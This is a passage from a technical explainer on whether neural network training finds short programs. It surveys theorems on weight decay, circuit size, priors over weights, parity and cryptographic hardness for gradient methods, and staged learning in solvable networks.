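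The more striking consequence concerns training with weight decay. Consider an ideal learner that scores each function by its loss on the data, in bits, plus the length of the shortest program that computes it. Weight decay replaces program length with the norm of the weights, multiplied by a coefficient. Musat proves that, with the right coefficient, the ideal learner's score for the function with the lowest penalised loss, divided by the lowest possible score, approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex.

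The penalty per unit should be about $\log_2$ of the lowest possible total. If this total is around a million bits, the penalty is about 20 bits per unit. A function with a million-bit program then takes 50,000 units, for a penalty of a million bits, which matches the program's length. A function with a 1,000-bit program takes about 100 units, for a penalty of 2,000 bits. This is twice the program's length, but an error of 1,000 bits hardly matters in a total of a million. Nobody knows the lowest total beforehand, but a rough estimate is enough, since doubling the estimate raises the penalty by only one bit per unit.

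This is a stronger reason to think that weight decay favours short programs than the usual remark that small weights are simpler. The guarantee is still weaker than Solomonoff's, which limits the extra loss to a fixed number of bits. A ratio of 1.01 at a million bits leaves an excess of 10,000 bits, and the theorem doesn't prevent the excess from growing with the task. Engineers also tend to use a form of weight decay that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, which isn't exactly equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss.

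The main limitation, which Musat acknowledges, is that these results concern the global optimum over every weight setting and network size. The paper proves nothing about how training could reach that optimum. The proof also covers only networks that can run indefinitely. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures. A language model that writes intermediate steps before answering is a kind of loop, but the proof hasn't been extended to ordinary language models. The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs. The authors say they checked every idea, but an independent check would be useful.

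Musat also asks whether random weights favour short programs as the universal prior does, and the partial answer is discouraging. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance that the norm falls below any fixed value goes to zero. If that number stays bounded, almost none of the networks ever output anything. A network can produce output only if some internal value has non-zero weights both into it and from it to the output, which is unlikely when non-zero weights are scarce. For a million weights of which ten are non-zero on average, the chance that the network ever outputs anything or stops is at most about 1 in 5,000.

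The universal prior, by contrast, gives every program a fixed positive probability. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function. Musat leaves open whether random networks with many non-zero weights give a sensible prior over programs. But a theorem about the smallest network for each function doesn't establish how often random weights produce that function.

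### Circuit size and networks that do not loop

For networks that do not loop, circuit size is a more natural measure than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proves a link between circuit size and weights for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates usually can't compute a real-valued function exactly, so Jacot asks how many gates it takes to get within an error of $\varepsilon$. If the number grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$, a lower $\gamma$ means a simpler function. At $\gamma=4$, for example, halving the error takes up to 16 times as many gates. The squared error on new data can fall as $N^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$ with $N$ examples, so $\gamma$ also affects how fast the function can be learned. The measured exponent for language models is 0.095, which corresponds to a $\gamma$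 of about 19 by this formula (Jacot gives 18), though the comparison is loose because language models don't use squared error.

Jacot's surprising discovery is that when $\gamma$ is above 2, the average of many simple functions is itself nearly as simple as they are. Suppose we want the average of a million functions to within 0.1, and each takes 10,000 gates at that accuracy. Computing them all would take ten billion gates. Averaging 100 of them chosen at random takes a million gates and has an error of about 0.1. It is more economical still to average many crude circuits and then add corrections from a few accurate ones. With $\gamma=4$, each doubling of accuracy makes the circuits 16 times larger but requires only an eighth as many of them. The total is then dominated by the most accurate circuits, so it is a constant times the cost of one function, however many functions go into the average.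 (The constant in the proof is about 1,700, so the method beats plain random sampling only when the permitted error is below about 0.02.)

In geometric terms, the set of simple functions is convex, up to a constant. This matters because downhill methods work well on convex problems, whereas nobody knows a way to find the smallest circuit that is much better than trying them all. However, a circuit has no slope to follow, because its gates are either present or absent. Jacot therefore looks for a continuous measure of a network's weights that plays the same role. The simplest version is

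$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i|\,\Bigl\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i}\Bigr\| ,$$

which counts each weight in proportion to its size and to its effect on the output. In the two-weight network, with $x^2$ averaging 1, this sum is 12 at both $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$, though their squared weights add up to 13 and 37. A dead neuron contributes nothing. In these respects $R_{\text{lin}}$ is a better measure of the effective program than the squared weights, and unlike Kolmogorov complexity it depends on the implementation.

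The link to circuits comes from deleting weights at random and scaling up those that remain, so that each weight's average value stays the same. If we are more likely to keep the weights that matter more, about $R_{\text{lin}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ weights are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. This argument is approximate because it ignores how deletions in different places interact. For the rigorous proof, Jacot uses a more complicated measure $R$, which is at least half as large as $R_{\text{lin}}$ and limits how errors pass from layer to layer.

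The final theorem has an upper and a lower bound, which show that a function has a small circuit if a network can approximate it with small $R$, and that the converse also holds. The two bounds don't quite meet, so translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. Someone who minimised $R$ to find a circuit of 1,000 gates might get one with a million, before counting constants and logarithmic factors. Jacot suspects that the worst cases are functions whose intermediate steps are highly irregular. The gap is much smaller for functions built by composing smooth pieces, which are closer to what Furman means by a program.

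Several conditions limit what the theorem implies about training. The functions must be continuous in a quantified sense, which excludes a simple step from 0 to 1 even though a tiny circuit can compute it. The measure $R$ isn't what weight decay reduces, and neither version of it is generally convex in the weights. The convexity holds only over the space of functions, where a downhill path can exist even if it is hard to follow by changing the weights. Jacot hopes this will lead to a proof that gradient descent finds an approximately smallest circuit, but describes that proof as a future goal.

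### Choosing the prior

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether one can design a penalty on a transformer's weights that favours short programs, rather than starting from an existing penalty such as weight decay. As in the earlier theorem about sending data, a sender transmits the weights and then the encoded labels. A prior over weights determines how many bits each setting of the weights takes to send.

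They prove that for some priors, as the transformers get larger, the shortest total message is within a constant of the shortest that any method of this kind can achieve. The proof uses ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, to build a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Adjustable inputs placed before the real input hold the program, and the number of layers limits its running time. The prior gives each program of $\ell$ bits a probability of $2^{-\ell}$ and every other setting of the weights a probability of zero. The proof shows that a suitable prior exists by turning the transformer into an interpreter and counting the length of the program it runs, so it gives no reason to think that an ordinary prior does the same.

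The other main theorem concerns a prior that could be used in training. It is a mixture of several bell curves, shared by groups of weights, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to transmit. If all layers also use the same weights, this prior has a similar guarantee, and gradient descent can be applied to the resulting objective.

Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. They set up one transformer by hand with ALTA and trained others from random weights:

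| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the weights (bits) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | New | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | New | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective was more than 3,000 times lower for the solution that generalised, but training from random weights never found it. Shaw and colleagues suggest one possible cause, based on a simpler experiment with a two-layer network. The bell curves tended to merge into one during training, which prevented the weights from forming clusters that would keep the objective low. Whatever the cause, the theorem about the best weights did not describe the weights that training found. This is a reason for caution about Musat's optimum too, though the penalty there is different.

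### Taking the prior as it comes

Lucius Bushnaq proposed that a uniform prior over the weights is enough to make Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks (which reuse the same weights at each step of a sequence) amount to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited time and memory.

The intuition comes from bit strings, where a uniform prior gives short programs more weight because they leave more bits free. Suppose a computer reads strings of exactly 1,000 bits, and one useful program takes up the first 100 while the rest have no effect. Then a fraction $2^{-100}$ of all strings run that program, while a 120-bit program gets only $2^{-120}$. A network's weights could play the part of the string, and a function that leaves many weights free would then occupy more of the volume of weight space.

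To turn this into a bound, suppose that a region of weights with prior probability $2^{-m}$ predicts the data well. As in Solomonoff's guarantee, a Bayesian learner's total loss is then at most about $m$ bits more than the loss of that region's predictions. The difficult part is showing that $m$ is close to program length, which requires that the network can imitate a small computer and that each extra bit of program needs only a little extra precision in the weights.

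Bushnaq has since said that his original sketch contains many mistakes and that a later post replaces it. That post, *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks. This is a weaker claim than full equivalence with bounded Solomonoff induction, because the bound requires only that good short programs get enough weight.

Watanabe's theory assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one source, but the bound in *From SLT to AIT* also covers data that differ from the training data. Bounds on total loss can cover such data because they apply to a whole sequence, whatever produces it. If a learner can lose at most 10,000 extra bits over two million examples, this limit still holds when the source changes halfway through, provided that a single short program predicts both halves well. However, the learner may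 incur much of this extra loss just after the change, so the bound doesn't guarantee that its first predictions after the change will be good.

Because of the limits on time and memory, the result also gives no comparable guarantee for a source that takes more steps or memory to predict than the network has. Like the rest of singular learning theory, it concerns a Bayesian learner and not SGD.

### What random networks compute

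Bushnaq's argument depends on how much of the weight space each function occupies. The random-weight experiments by Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their co-authors, mentioned in the previous section, directly measured this for small networks with seven true-or-false inputs. These inputs can be set in 128 ways, so a function is a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ functions.

The probabilities differed enormously, and simple functions were far more common than they would be if all functions were equally likely. The pattern is consistent with an upper limit of the form

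$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is again the compressed length of the function's string, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. The constant $a$ gives the strength of the simplicity bias that Furman and the commenter under his essay left unspecified.

As with the one-per-cent learner described earlier, the number of complicated functions, about $2^K$ at complexity $K$, can outweigh a weak bias. As an idealised example, suppose that the limit holds with equality and complexities run from 0 to 128 bits. If $a=1$, every level of complexity gets an equal share of the total, so functions simpler than 20 bits get about 16 per cent. If $a=\tfrac12$, they get less than one part in ten quadrillion.

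Mingard, Louis and their co-authors changed the strength of the bias by varying the variance of the initial weights. In networks whose neurons' outputs level off for large inputs, a small variance tends to make similar inputs more alike from layer to layer, while a large one tends to drive them apart. Raising the variance far enough therefore makes the network's output more erratic and flattens the relation between probability and complexity, which means a smaller $a$. The networks with a weaker bias also generalised worse on simple targets after training. This is better evidence than the original correlation, because the bias was changed while the architecture stayed the same. It also shows that simplicity bias isn't a fixed property of neural networks, since the choice of initial variance can weaken it.

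People disagree about what these results explain. Mingard et al. argue that SGD finds each function about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. If so, the bias present at initialisation would explain much of why trained networks generalise. Critics reply that local search is very different from random sampling, because a solution can occupy a large volume of weight space and still have no path to it from a typical starting point. They add that there is little evidence on how well a true Bayesian learner with such a prior would generalise on large problems, since nobody can run one.

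The critics seem right that a solution's volume can't be the whole explanation. In the parity experiment above, for example, training missed a simple solution. The small networks show that the starting distribution can matter, but a 128-bit string leaves little room for long programs, so the measurements can't establish a general preference for short ones. Musat notes that the findings for non-looped networks were positive, unlike the discouraging result for looped ones. These results are compatible because the positive findings concern small networks that always give an answer, while the discouraging result concerns networks of unlimited size that may never give one.

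The results cover different parts of the hypothesis:

| Work | Which functions small or cheap weights can represent | What a prior over weights favours | What training finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Proof that the smallest norm approaches $K/\log_2 K$ units in looped transformers | Partial negative result for independent random weights | No result; the theorem concerns the global optimum |
| Jacot | Proof that circuit size and a weighted norm limit each other, with a gap of up to a square | No result | No result; convergence is a future goal |
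| Shaw and colleagues | Proof that transformers can run any program within their time and memory | Proof that specially designed priors can charge for program length | Training missed the cheap solution to parity |
| Bushnaq | Relies on networks that can imitate a small computer | Error bound for a Bayesian learner | No result for SGD |
| Mingard, Louis and co-authors | No general theorem | Measured bias towards compressible functions in small networks | Measured agreement with random sampling, of disputed significance |

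## Non-convexity: why finding the program should be hard

None of these theorems shows that training reaches the weights in question. The usual reason for doubt is that the loss is non-convex. A loss is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Small steps downhill on a convex loss approach its lowest value. The mean squared error is convex in the network's outputs, but rarely in the network's weights.

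### How a bowl turns into a saddle

With the single input $x=1$, the two-weight network outputs $s = w_1w_2$, and its loss for the target 6 is $(s-6)^2$. As a function of $s$, this is a parabola with one lowest point. As a function of the weights, the loss and its gradient are

$$L(w) = (w_1w_2-6)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = 2\,(w_1w_2-6)\,(w_2,\;w_1) .$$

The loss and its gradient are zero along the curve $w_1w_2=6$, which has two branches, one through $(2,3)$ and the other through $(-2,-3)$. The gradient is also zero at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 36. Moving to $(0.1, 0.1)$ lowers the loss to 35.88, while moving to $(0.1,-0.1)$ raises it to 36.12. So $(0,0)$ is a saddle point, with a curvature of −12 in the first direction and +12 in the second.

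Any path from one branch to the other must cross an axis, where the product is zero and the loss is 36, so a barrier separates two equally good solutions. Yet with very small steps, gradient descent from a random start almost always reaches one of the branches. The only exceptions are runs that start with $w_2$ exactly equal to $-w_1$, which end at the saddle.

Non-convexity therefore allows training to fail but doesn't show that it will. There are three better reasons to expect difficulty. Fitting even a tiny network is hard in the worst case, cryptography gives examples of short programs that no fast learner can find, and for some simple targets the gradient contains almost no information about the answer.

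### Fitting three neurons

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network agree with a given list of examples. A fast method for this problem would give fast methods for many other problems, including some in scheduling and route planning, for which decades of effort have found none.

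The case where the output neuron fires only when both hidden neurons do shows where the difficulty could come from. Each hidden neuron divides the inputs with a plane. Every example labelled 1 must lie on the firing side of both planes, and every example labelled 0 must be cut off by at least one of them. If we knew which plane should cut off each example labelled 0, we could find the planes quickly. But with 100 such examples, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to divide them between the two planes.

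Blum and Rivest left open whether the hardness result extends to smooth neurons. Later work showed that the problem is also hard for one piecewise-linear kind of neuron, but trivial for some smooth neurons.

We can conclude little about ordinary training from the theorem, because it concerns a method that must succeed on every possible list of examples, including lists designed to encode a difficult puzzle. It also fixes the network at three neurons and requires a perfect fit. With more neurons, the construction by Zhang and his co-authors fits any labels without a search. Blum and Rivest themselves advised looking for a suitable network and a suitable way to encode the inputs.

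However, adding neurons is only a partial escape for the program synthesis hypothesis, because the memorising construction doesn't provide a simple fit.

### Programs protected by cryptography

Even when a worst-case theorem holds, hard examples can still be rare. Pseudorandom functions, however, are hard to learn on average. They come in families, and each function in a family has a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no polynomial-time method can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even if the method can choose the inputs. A fast learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance could be used to tell them apart, so no such learner exists. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, traces this observation to Leslie Valiant in 1984.

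Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is a single bit. The program is short, since it consists of the key and a fixed recipe for using it. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 150 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But there are $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys, and a computer that tested $10^{18}$ of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

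A modest network could run such a program. Naor and Reingold proved that circuits of majority gates only five layers deep can compute pseudorandom functions, provided that factoring a certain kind of large number is hard. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, which a single threshold neuron can do. So some settings of the weights solve the task, but under the same assumption no fast training method can find them from examples.

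Even a single neuron can be hard to learn. Earlier work showed that gradient methods can't learn neurons whose output rises and falls periodically with the weighted sum of their inputs. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends this result to every polynomial-time algorithm, under a cryptographic assumption and with slight noise in the labels.

Photographs and sentences are not ciphers, so these results don't predict that training will fail on them.

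### Ten bits among fifty

Parity problems are a much milder test and involve no secret keys. Each input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among $k$ particular bits is odd or even. The learner has to work out which $k$ bits count. With $n=50$, there are 19,600 possible subsets for $k=3$ and about $10^{10}$ for $k=10$.

Specifying the subset takes only about 14 bits for $k=3$ and 33 bits for $k=10$. Identifying it also takes very few examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so after 24 examples for $k=3$, or 43 for $k=10$, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is about one in a thousand.

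A nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one. If we write each 1 as −1 and each 0 as +1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose the label is $x_1x_2x_3$ and we guess $x_1x_2x_4$. Two of our three bits are right, but the guess agrees with the label exactly when $x_3=x_4$, so its accuracy is only 50 per cent.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to gradients. Take a collection $H$ of possible targets that are uncorrelated with one another, as parities are, and pick one at random. At any fixed weights $w$, the variance of the exact gradient from one target to another is at most

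$$\frac{G(w)^2}{|H|},$$

where $G(w)$ limits the typical size of the derivative of the network's output. The gradient therefore typically changes with the target by at most $G/140$ for $k=3$, and by about $G/100{,}000$ for $k=10$. The rest of the gradient is the same whichever bits count, so it can't help to find them. The bound applies to every architecture.

In their experiment, the subset could be of any size, so there were $2^d$ possibilities for $d$ bits. They used a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ neurons, which is wide enough to represent every parity. It became less accurate as $d$ grew, and at about 30 bits it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. The slope is almost the same for every target parity, so following it doesn't lead the network towards the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors emphasise that bad valleys and saddles don't seem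 to be the cause of the failure.

Theorists describe the limit more generally with the statistical query model. In this model, a learner never sees individual examples. It asks for averages over the data and receives answers with an error of up to $\tau$. Because parities are uncorrelated, the answer to any one question can differ by more than $\tau$ from its usual value for at most about $1/\tau^2$ of them. With $\tau = 0.01$, each question can test at most 10,000 subsets. Two questions might be enough for $k=3$, but $k=10$ requires about a million. (One gradient answers a question for every weight, so the bound limits the total computation and not the number of steps.)

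The larger subset takes 19 more bits to specify than the smaller one, so there are about $2^{19}$ times as many candidates. On this problem, each extra bit adds about as much work for a learner given only averages as it does for Levin search, so such a learner has no advantage over trying the subsets in turn.

Some other algorithms do better. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, because its label depends on whether the relevant bits add up to an odd or an even number. Given slightly more than 50 examples, Gaussian elimination solves these equations in roughly $50^3 = 125{,}000$ operations, whatever $k$ is. This works because the method uses individual examples exactly. It fails if some labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every algorithm then needs time that grows roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$.

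### How SGD finds small parities

SGD does surprisingly well when $k$ is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh examples at every step and no information that only a few bits mattered. For every combination of network, batch size, loss and starting distribution tested, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. Several kinds of network also solved $n=50$, $k=3$.

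In most runs, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that these runs were not random searches that eventually got lucky. A random search is more likely to finish on its first attempt than on any later one, but none of a million runs succeeded near the beginning. The time a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Making the network wider, which would be like running more random searches in parallel, stopped helping beyond a certain size.

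They attribute the success to a faint signal in the gradient. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$, all its weights equal 1, and the loss rewards agreement between its output and the label. The gradient for a weight then measures how well the product of the label and that weight's input predicts whether the sum of the inputs is positive. This product contains $k-1$ bits if the input is relevant, because a bit times itself is 1, and $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant. A product of fewer bits predicts the sign of the sum slightly better, so the weights on relevant inputs have larger gradients.

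With 51 inputs (an odd number avoids ties) and $k=4$, the gradients are about 0.0011 in size for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the others. Averaging over ten million examples is enough to separate them. With $k=10$, the relevant gradients shrink to about 0.0000013. Since the noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, separating them from the others would take nearly six trillion examples.

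Barak and colleagues turned this observation into a proof that SGD learns sparse parities in a network with one hidden layer. The proof covers only even $k$ and a special choice of starting weights, and it needs batches of more than $n^k$ examples. The experiments also worked with ordinary random weights and even with one example per step, which the theorem doesn't cover. The neural tangent kernel can't explain learning in narrow networks, because it has too few fixed features there to represent all the parities.

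These results are encouraging because SGD benefits from a small $k$ without being designed to. However, the number of steps still grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, and the exponent was higher for larger problems. That is close to the best the statistical query bound allows. A modern computer can check ten billion candidates, but there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000.

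### Three images and one answer

In real tasks, the network also has to learn the pieces it combines. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a simple case from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing one straight line that slopes upwards (+1) or downwards (−1). The network receives $k$ such images and has to output the product of their signs. It applies the same small image classifier to each image and passes the scores to a second network.

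Each half of the task is easy by itself. But when the whole system was trained on the final answers, it learned the task for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also supplied the correct sign of each image, the system quickly reached a good solution for every $k$ tested, within a 2,500-step run.

A rough calculation shows why three images are much harder than two. Suppose the image classifier starts with 55 per cent accuracy, so its predictions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. Training can use the final answer to correct the prediction for one image only by relying on the predictions for the others. This weakens the feedback to about 0.1 of its full strength with two images, and to about 0.01 with three, because two unreliable predictions then have to be multiplied together.

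Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' measurements and analysis agree with this account. Even when $k$ was 3, the useful part of the gradient at the start of training was tiny compared with its random variation. For a simplified version of the task, they proved that the information in the gradient shrinks exponentially with $k$. They attribute the failure to noisy gradients that contain little information, rather than to local minima, the explanation that was given for an earlier experiment of the same kind.

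### What a Bayesian learner would find

The parity problem shows a gap between what a network can learn in principle and what SGD learns. A network with 520 weights and ten hidden $\max(0,z)$ neurons can compute a parity of ten bits out of 50. Suppose each weight has 16 bits, and a Bayesian learner starts by giving every setting of the weights the same probability, $2^{-8320}$. By the argument behind Solomonoff's regret bound, the learner gives the correct label a probability of one half or less at most 8,320 times, however many examples it is given. A gradient method that uses only approximate averages must do work on the order of $10^{10}$ on the same problem.

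Both learners use the same network, and the Bayesian one doesn't need a preference for short programs. It does better because it can consider all $2^{8320}$ settings, which no computer could do. So a theorem about the Bayesian learner, like those of singular learning theory, can be correct while SGD on the same network learns nothing. Mingard, Louis and their co-authors propose that SGD finds functions about as often as random sampling does, but this can't hold for targets like this one.

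The claim that training finds the simplest program that fits is therefore false without restrictions. A correct theorem has to be restricted to a class of programs that training can reach. A limit on length won't define this class, because many longer programs are easy to learn. For example, a linear rule with 50 arbitrary weights takes hundreds of bits to write down, but gradient descent finds it easily.

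The class also has to depend on the data. Suppose each of the 50 bits is zero three-quarters of the time instead of half. The label now correlates slightly with single bits. For $k=10$, the average product of a bit and the label is about 0.0020 if the bit is relevant and 0.0005 if it isn't, and about ten million examples are enough to detect the difference. The program and its length haven't changed, but a method that uses only averages can now find it. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a helpful distribution.

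*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) gives an early theorem that specifies such a class. The class is a family of data distributions on which a gradient method, training one layer at a time, learns deep circuits that shallow networks can't represent efficiently. It is probably too small to describe ordinary training. Barak and colleagues constructed a task on which training layer by layer does no better than chance, while training all the layers together reaches nearly perfect accuracy.

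### A network built to run another algorithm

The hardness of parities for gradient methods depends on averaging, and SGD with one example per step does no averaging. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this to prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then SGD can train a suitably constructed network of polynomial size, with particular starting weights, to almost the same accuracy. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target, and training can tolerate a little noise.

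The proof constructs the network so that training it runs the other algorithm. The weights serve as the algorithm's memory, and each gradient step updates them as the algorithm would. For parities, the algorithm could be Gaussian elimination. This method cannot learn pseudorandom functions, because no fast algorithm learns them.

The construction fails when each step averages over all the data. Abbe and Sandon proved that, in this case, even tiny random noise in each step prevents a network of polynomial size from learning parities over subsets of any size, whatever its starting weights. For large $n$, the theorem holds for up to $2^{n/10}$ steps and a noise variance as small as $2^{-n/10}$. With 1,000 bits, that means about $10^{30}$ steps and a variance of about $10^{-30}$.

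When the batch size is between one example and all of them, what SGD can learn depends on how precisely the gradient is computed. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, compared the batch size $b$ with the gradient's rounding error $\rho$. SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if $b\rho$ is small enough, but it can do no more than a statistical query learner if $b\rho^2$ is large enough. Intuitively, one example contributes about $1/b$ of the average gradient, and rounding erases that contribution if $\rho$ is much larger than $1/b$.

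This theorem has little bearing on the networks people train. Engineers start from random weights, while in Abbe and Sandon's construction, a designer writes a learning algorithm into the weights beforehand and uses SGD to run it. They acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with SGD in this way. The theorem is mainly useful as a warning to theorists, because anyone who wants to prove that SGD can't learn some learnable task must restrict the starting weights, the batch size or the precision.

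Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random starting weights fails, even without added noise, if the target's average squared correlation with the functions of randomly initialised networks is extremely small. If they are right, theorists could use this condition to identify some unreachable targets before training, but the remaining targets wouldn't necessarily be reachable.

### Showing the steps

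The experiment with sloping lines suggests that supplying the intermediate answers is a more practical way around the barrier. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves how much this can help for parities of $d/2$ bits out of $d$. If the training data include the results of suitable sub-tasks, a simple sequence model reaches any desired accuracy in a number of gradient updates polynomial in $d$. Without those results, its accuracy stays close to chance unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$.

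Intermediate labels make the search much smaller. Suppose ten of 50 input bits are relevant, and the data include the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. Each of the nine steps combines two items, each either an input bit or an earlier result. Even if the learner has to consider every possible pair at every step, there are only about 13,000 pairs, compared with ten billion subsets of ten bits. Each step also has its own label, so the learner can tell immediately whether a choice is correct.

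Language models can learn from written steps in a similar way, because they predict a worked solution (a chain of thought) one piece at a time. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies a simple model of this, in which a rule repeatedly applies one linear threshold to everything written so far and appends the result. Learning the rule from only the input and the final result is hard under cryptographic assumptions. If one source also shows all the intermediate results, an efficient learner exists, because every step is then an example of an ordinary linear threshold.

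The paper also considers whether learning is hard when the written steps come from several sources that use different methods. Hardness is more difficult to prove in this case, because the steps may reveal enough about the target to make learning easy. The question matters for language models because their training text comes from many writers who work in different ways.

An efficient learner in this sense need not be SGD on a standard network, so other theorists have studied transformers directly. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses how gradients build up the right combinations of features during training. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on functions that depend on only a few of their input bits.

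Results like these may help explain why language models can learn long calculations, since textbooks, solutions and code often set out the steps. They also complicate the program synthesis hypothesis, because if the steps were in the data, training didn't have to discover the whole program. The addition network is a better example of discovery, because it saw only pairs of numbers and their sums.

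Most photographs also come with only a final label, so an image classifier needs some other guidance. Some of it likely comes from the parts of an object, which are each informative on their own. A wheel makes a car more likely even if the network can't yet recognise windows, whereas knowing two of the three bits in a parity doesn't help predict the label.

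## Following the path of training: solvable models and learning in stages

A clue like the wheel is useful because training can learn it first and then build on it. Theorists have worked out how this happens in networks simple enough to solve, starting with the two-weight network.

### How long a pattern takes to learn

Call the weights $a$ and $b$, let the target be $sx$, and let the loss be half the mean squared error, with $x^2$ averaging 1. Assume the steps are so small that the weights move smoothly, which theorists call gradient flow. Then $a$ changes at the rate $b(s-ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(s-ab)$. Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product $u=ab$ obeys

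$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

The factor $s-u$ slows learning near the target, and the factor $u$ slows it near zero. Starting from $u_0$, the product reaches half of its target at time

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

With $u_0=0.001$, this is about 1.33 for $s=3$ and 3.45 for $s=1$. At time 2, the stronger pattern has reached 98 per cent of its target and the weaker one has reached 5 per cent.

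With a single weight $u$ in place of the product, the equation would be $du/dt = s-u$, and both patterns, starting from zero, would be half learned at time 0.69. Both models have the same loss as a function of their output, so the order of learning comes from how the weights combine. The stages separate further when the weights start smaller or when there are more layers. From $u_0=0.000001$, the patterns are half learned at times 2.5 and 6.9. With a product of three equal weights and $u_0=0.001$, the times are 3.1 and 9.1.

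A deep linear network multiplies matrices instead of single weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this case in 2013 for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the task. Training then splits into independent problems like the one above, one for each singular mode. A singular mode is a pattern that links one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs, with a strength $s$. For example,

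$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part has strength 3 and depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The second has strength 1 and depends only on their difference. At time 2, a two-layer network has learned nearly all of the first part and very little of the second, so it treats the two inputs almost alike and learns to distinguish them later.

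The network learns modes in order of strength, so it would learn a strong mode with a million random digits in its directions before a weaker one that takes a line to write down. Learning only a few modes at first still looks like a simplicity bias, because a map with few modes has a short description. Three modes between 100 inputs and 100 outputs take 591 numbers, compared with 10,000 for an arbitrary matrix. Simon and colleagues point out that non-linear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. A linear network only computes linear maps, so studying one can't show why a non-linear network would build an algorithm.

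### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study non-linear targets in which one part makes the next easier to learn. The inputs are $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and only a few of them matter. Compare these two targets:

$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4 .$$

The first is a four-bit parity. Its relevant bits, four of the 100 inputs, start with a correlation of only about 0.001 with the gradient, and SGD has to find all four together. In the second, called a staircase, SGD can find $z_1$ immediately because $z_1$ affects the output by itself.

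In the shorter staircase $z_1+z_1z_2$, learning the first bit helps a network learn the second. Over all inputs, $z_2$ is uncorrelated with the target. But if a neuron has learned to fire only when $z_1=1$, its gradient can pick up $z_2$, because the target equals $1+z_2$ on those inputs.

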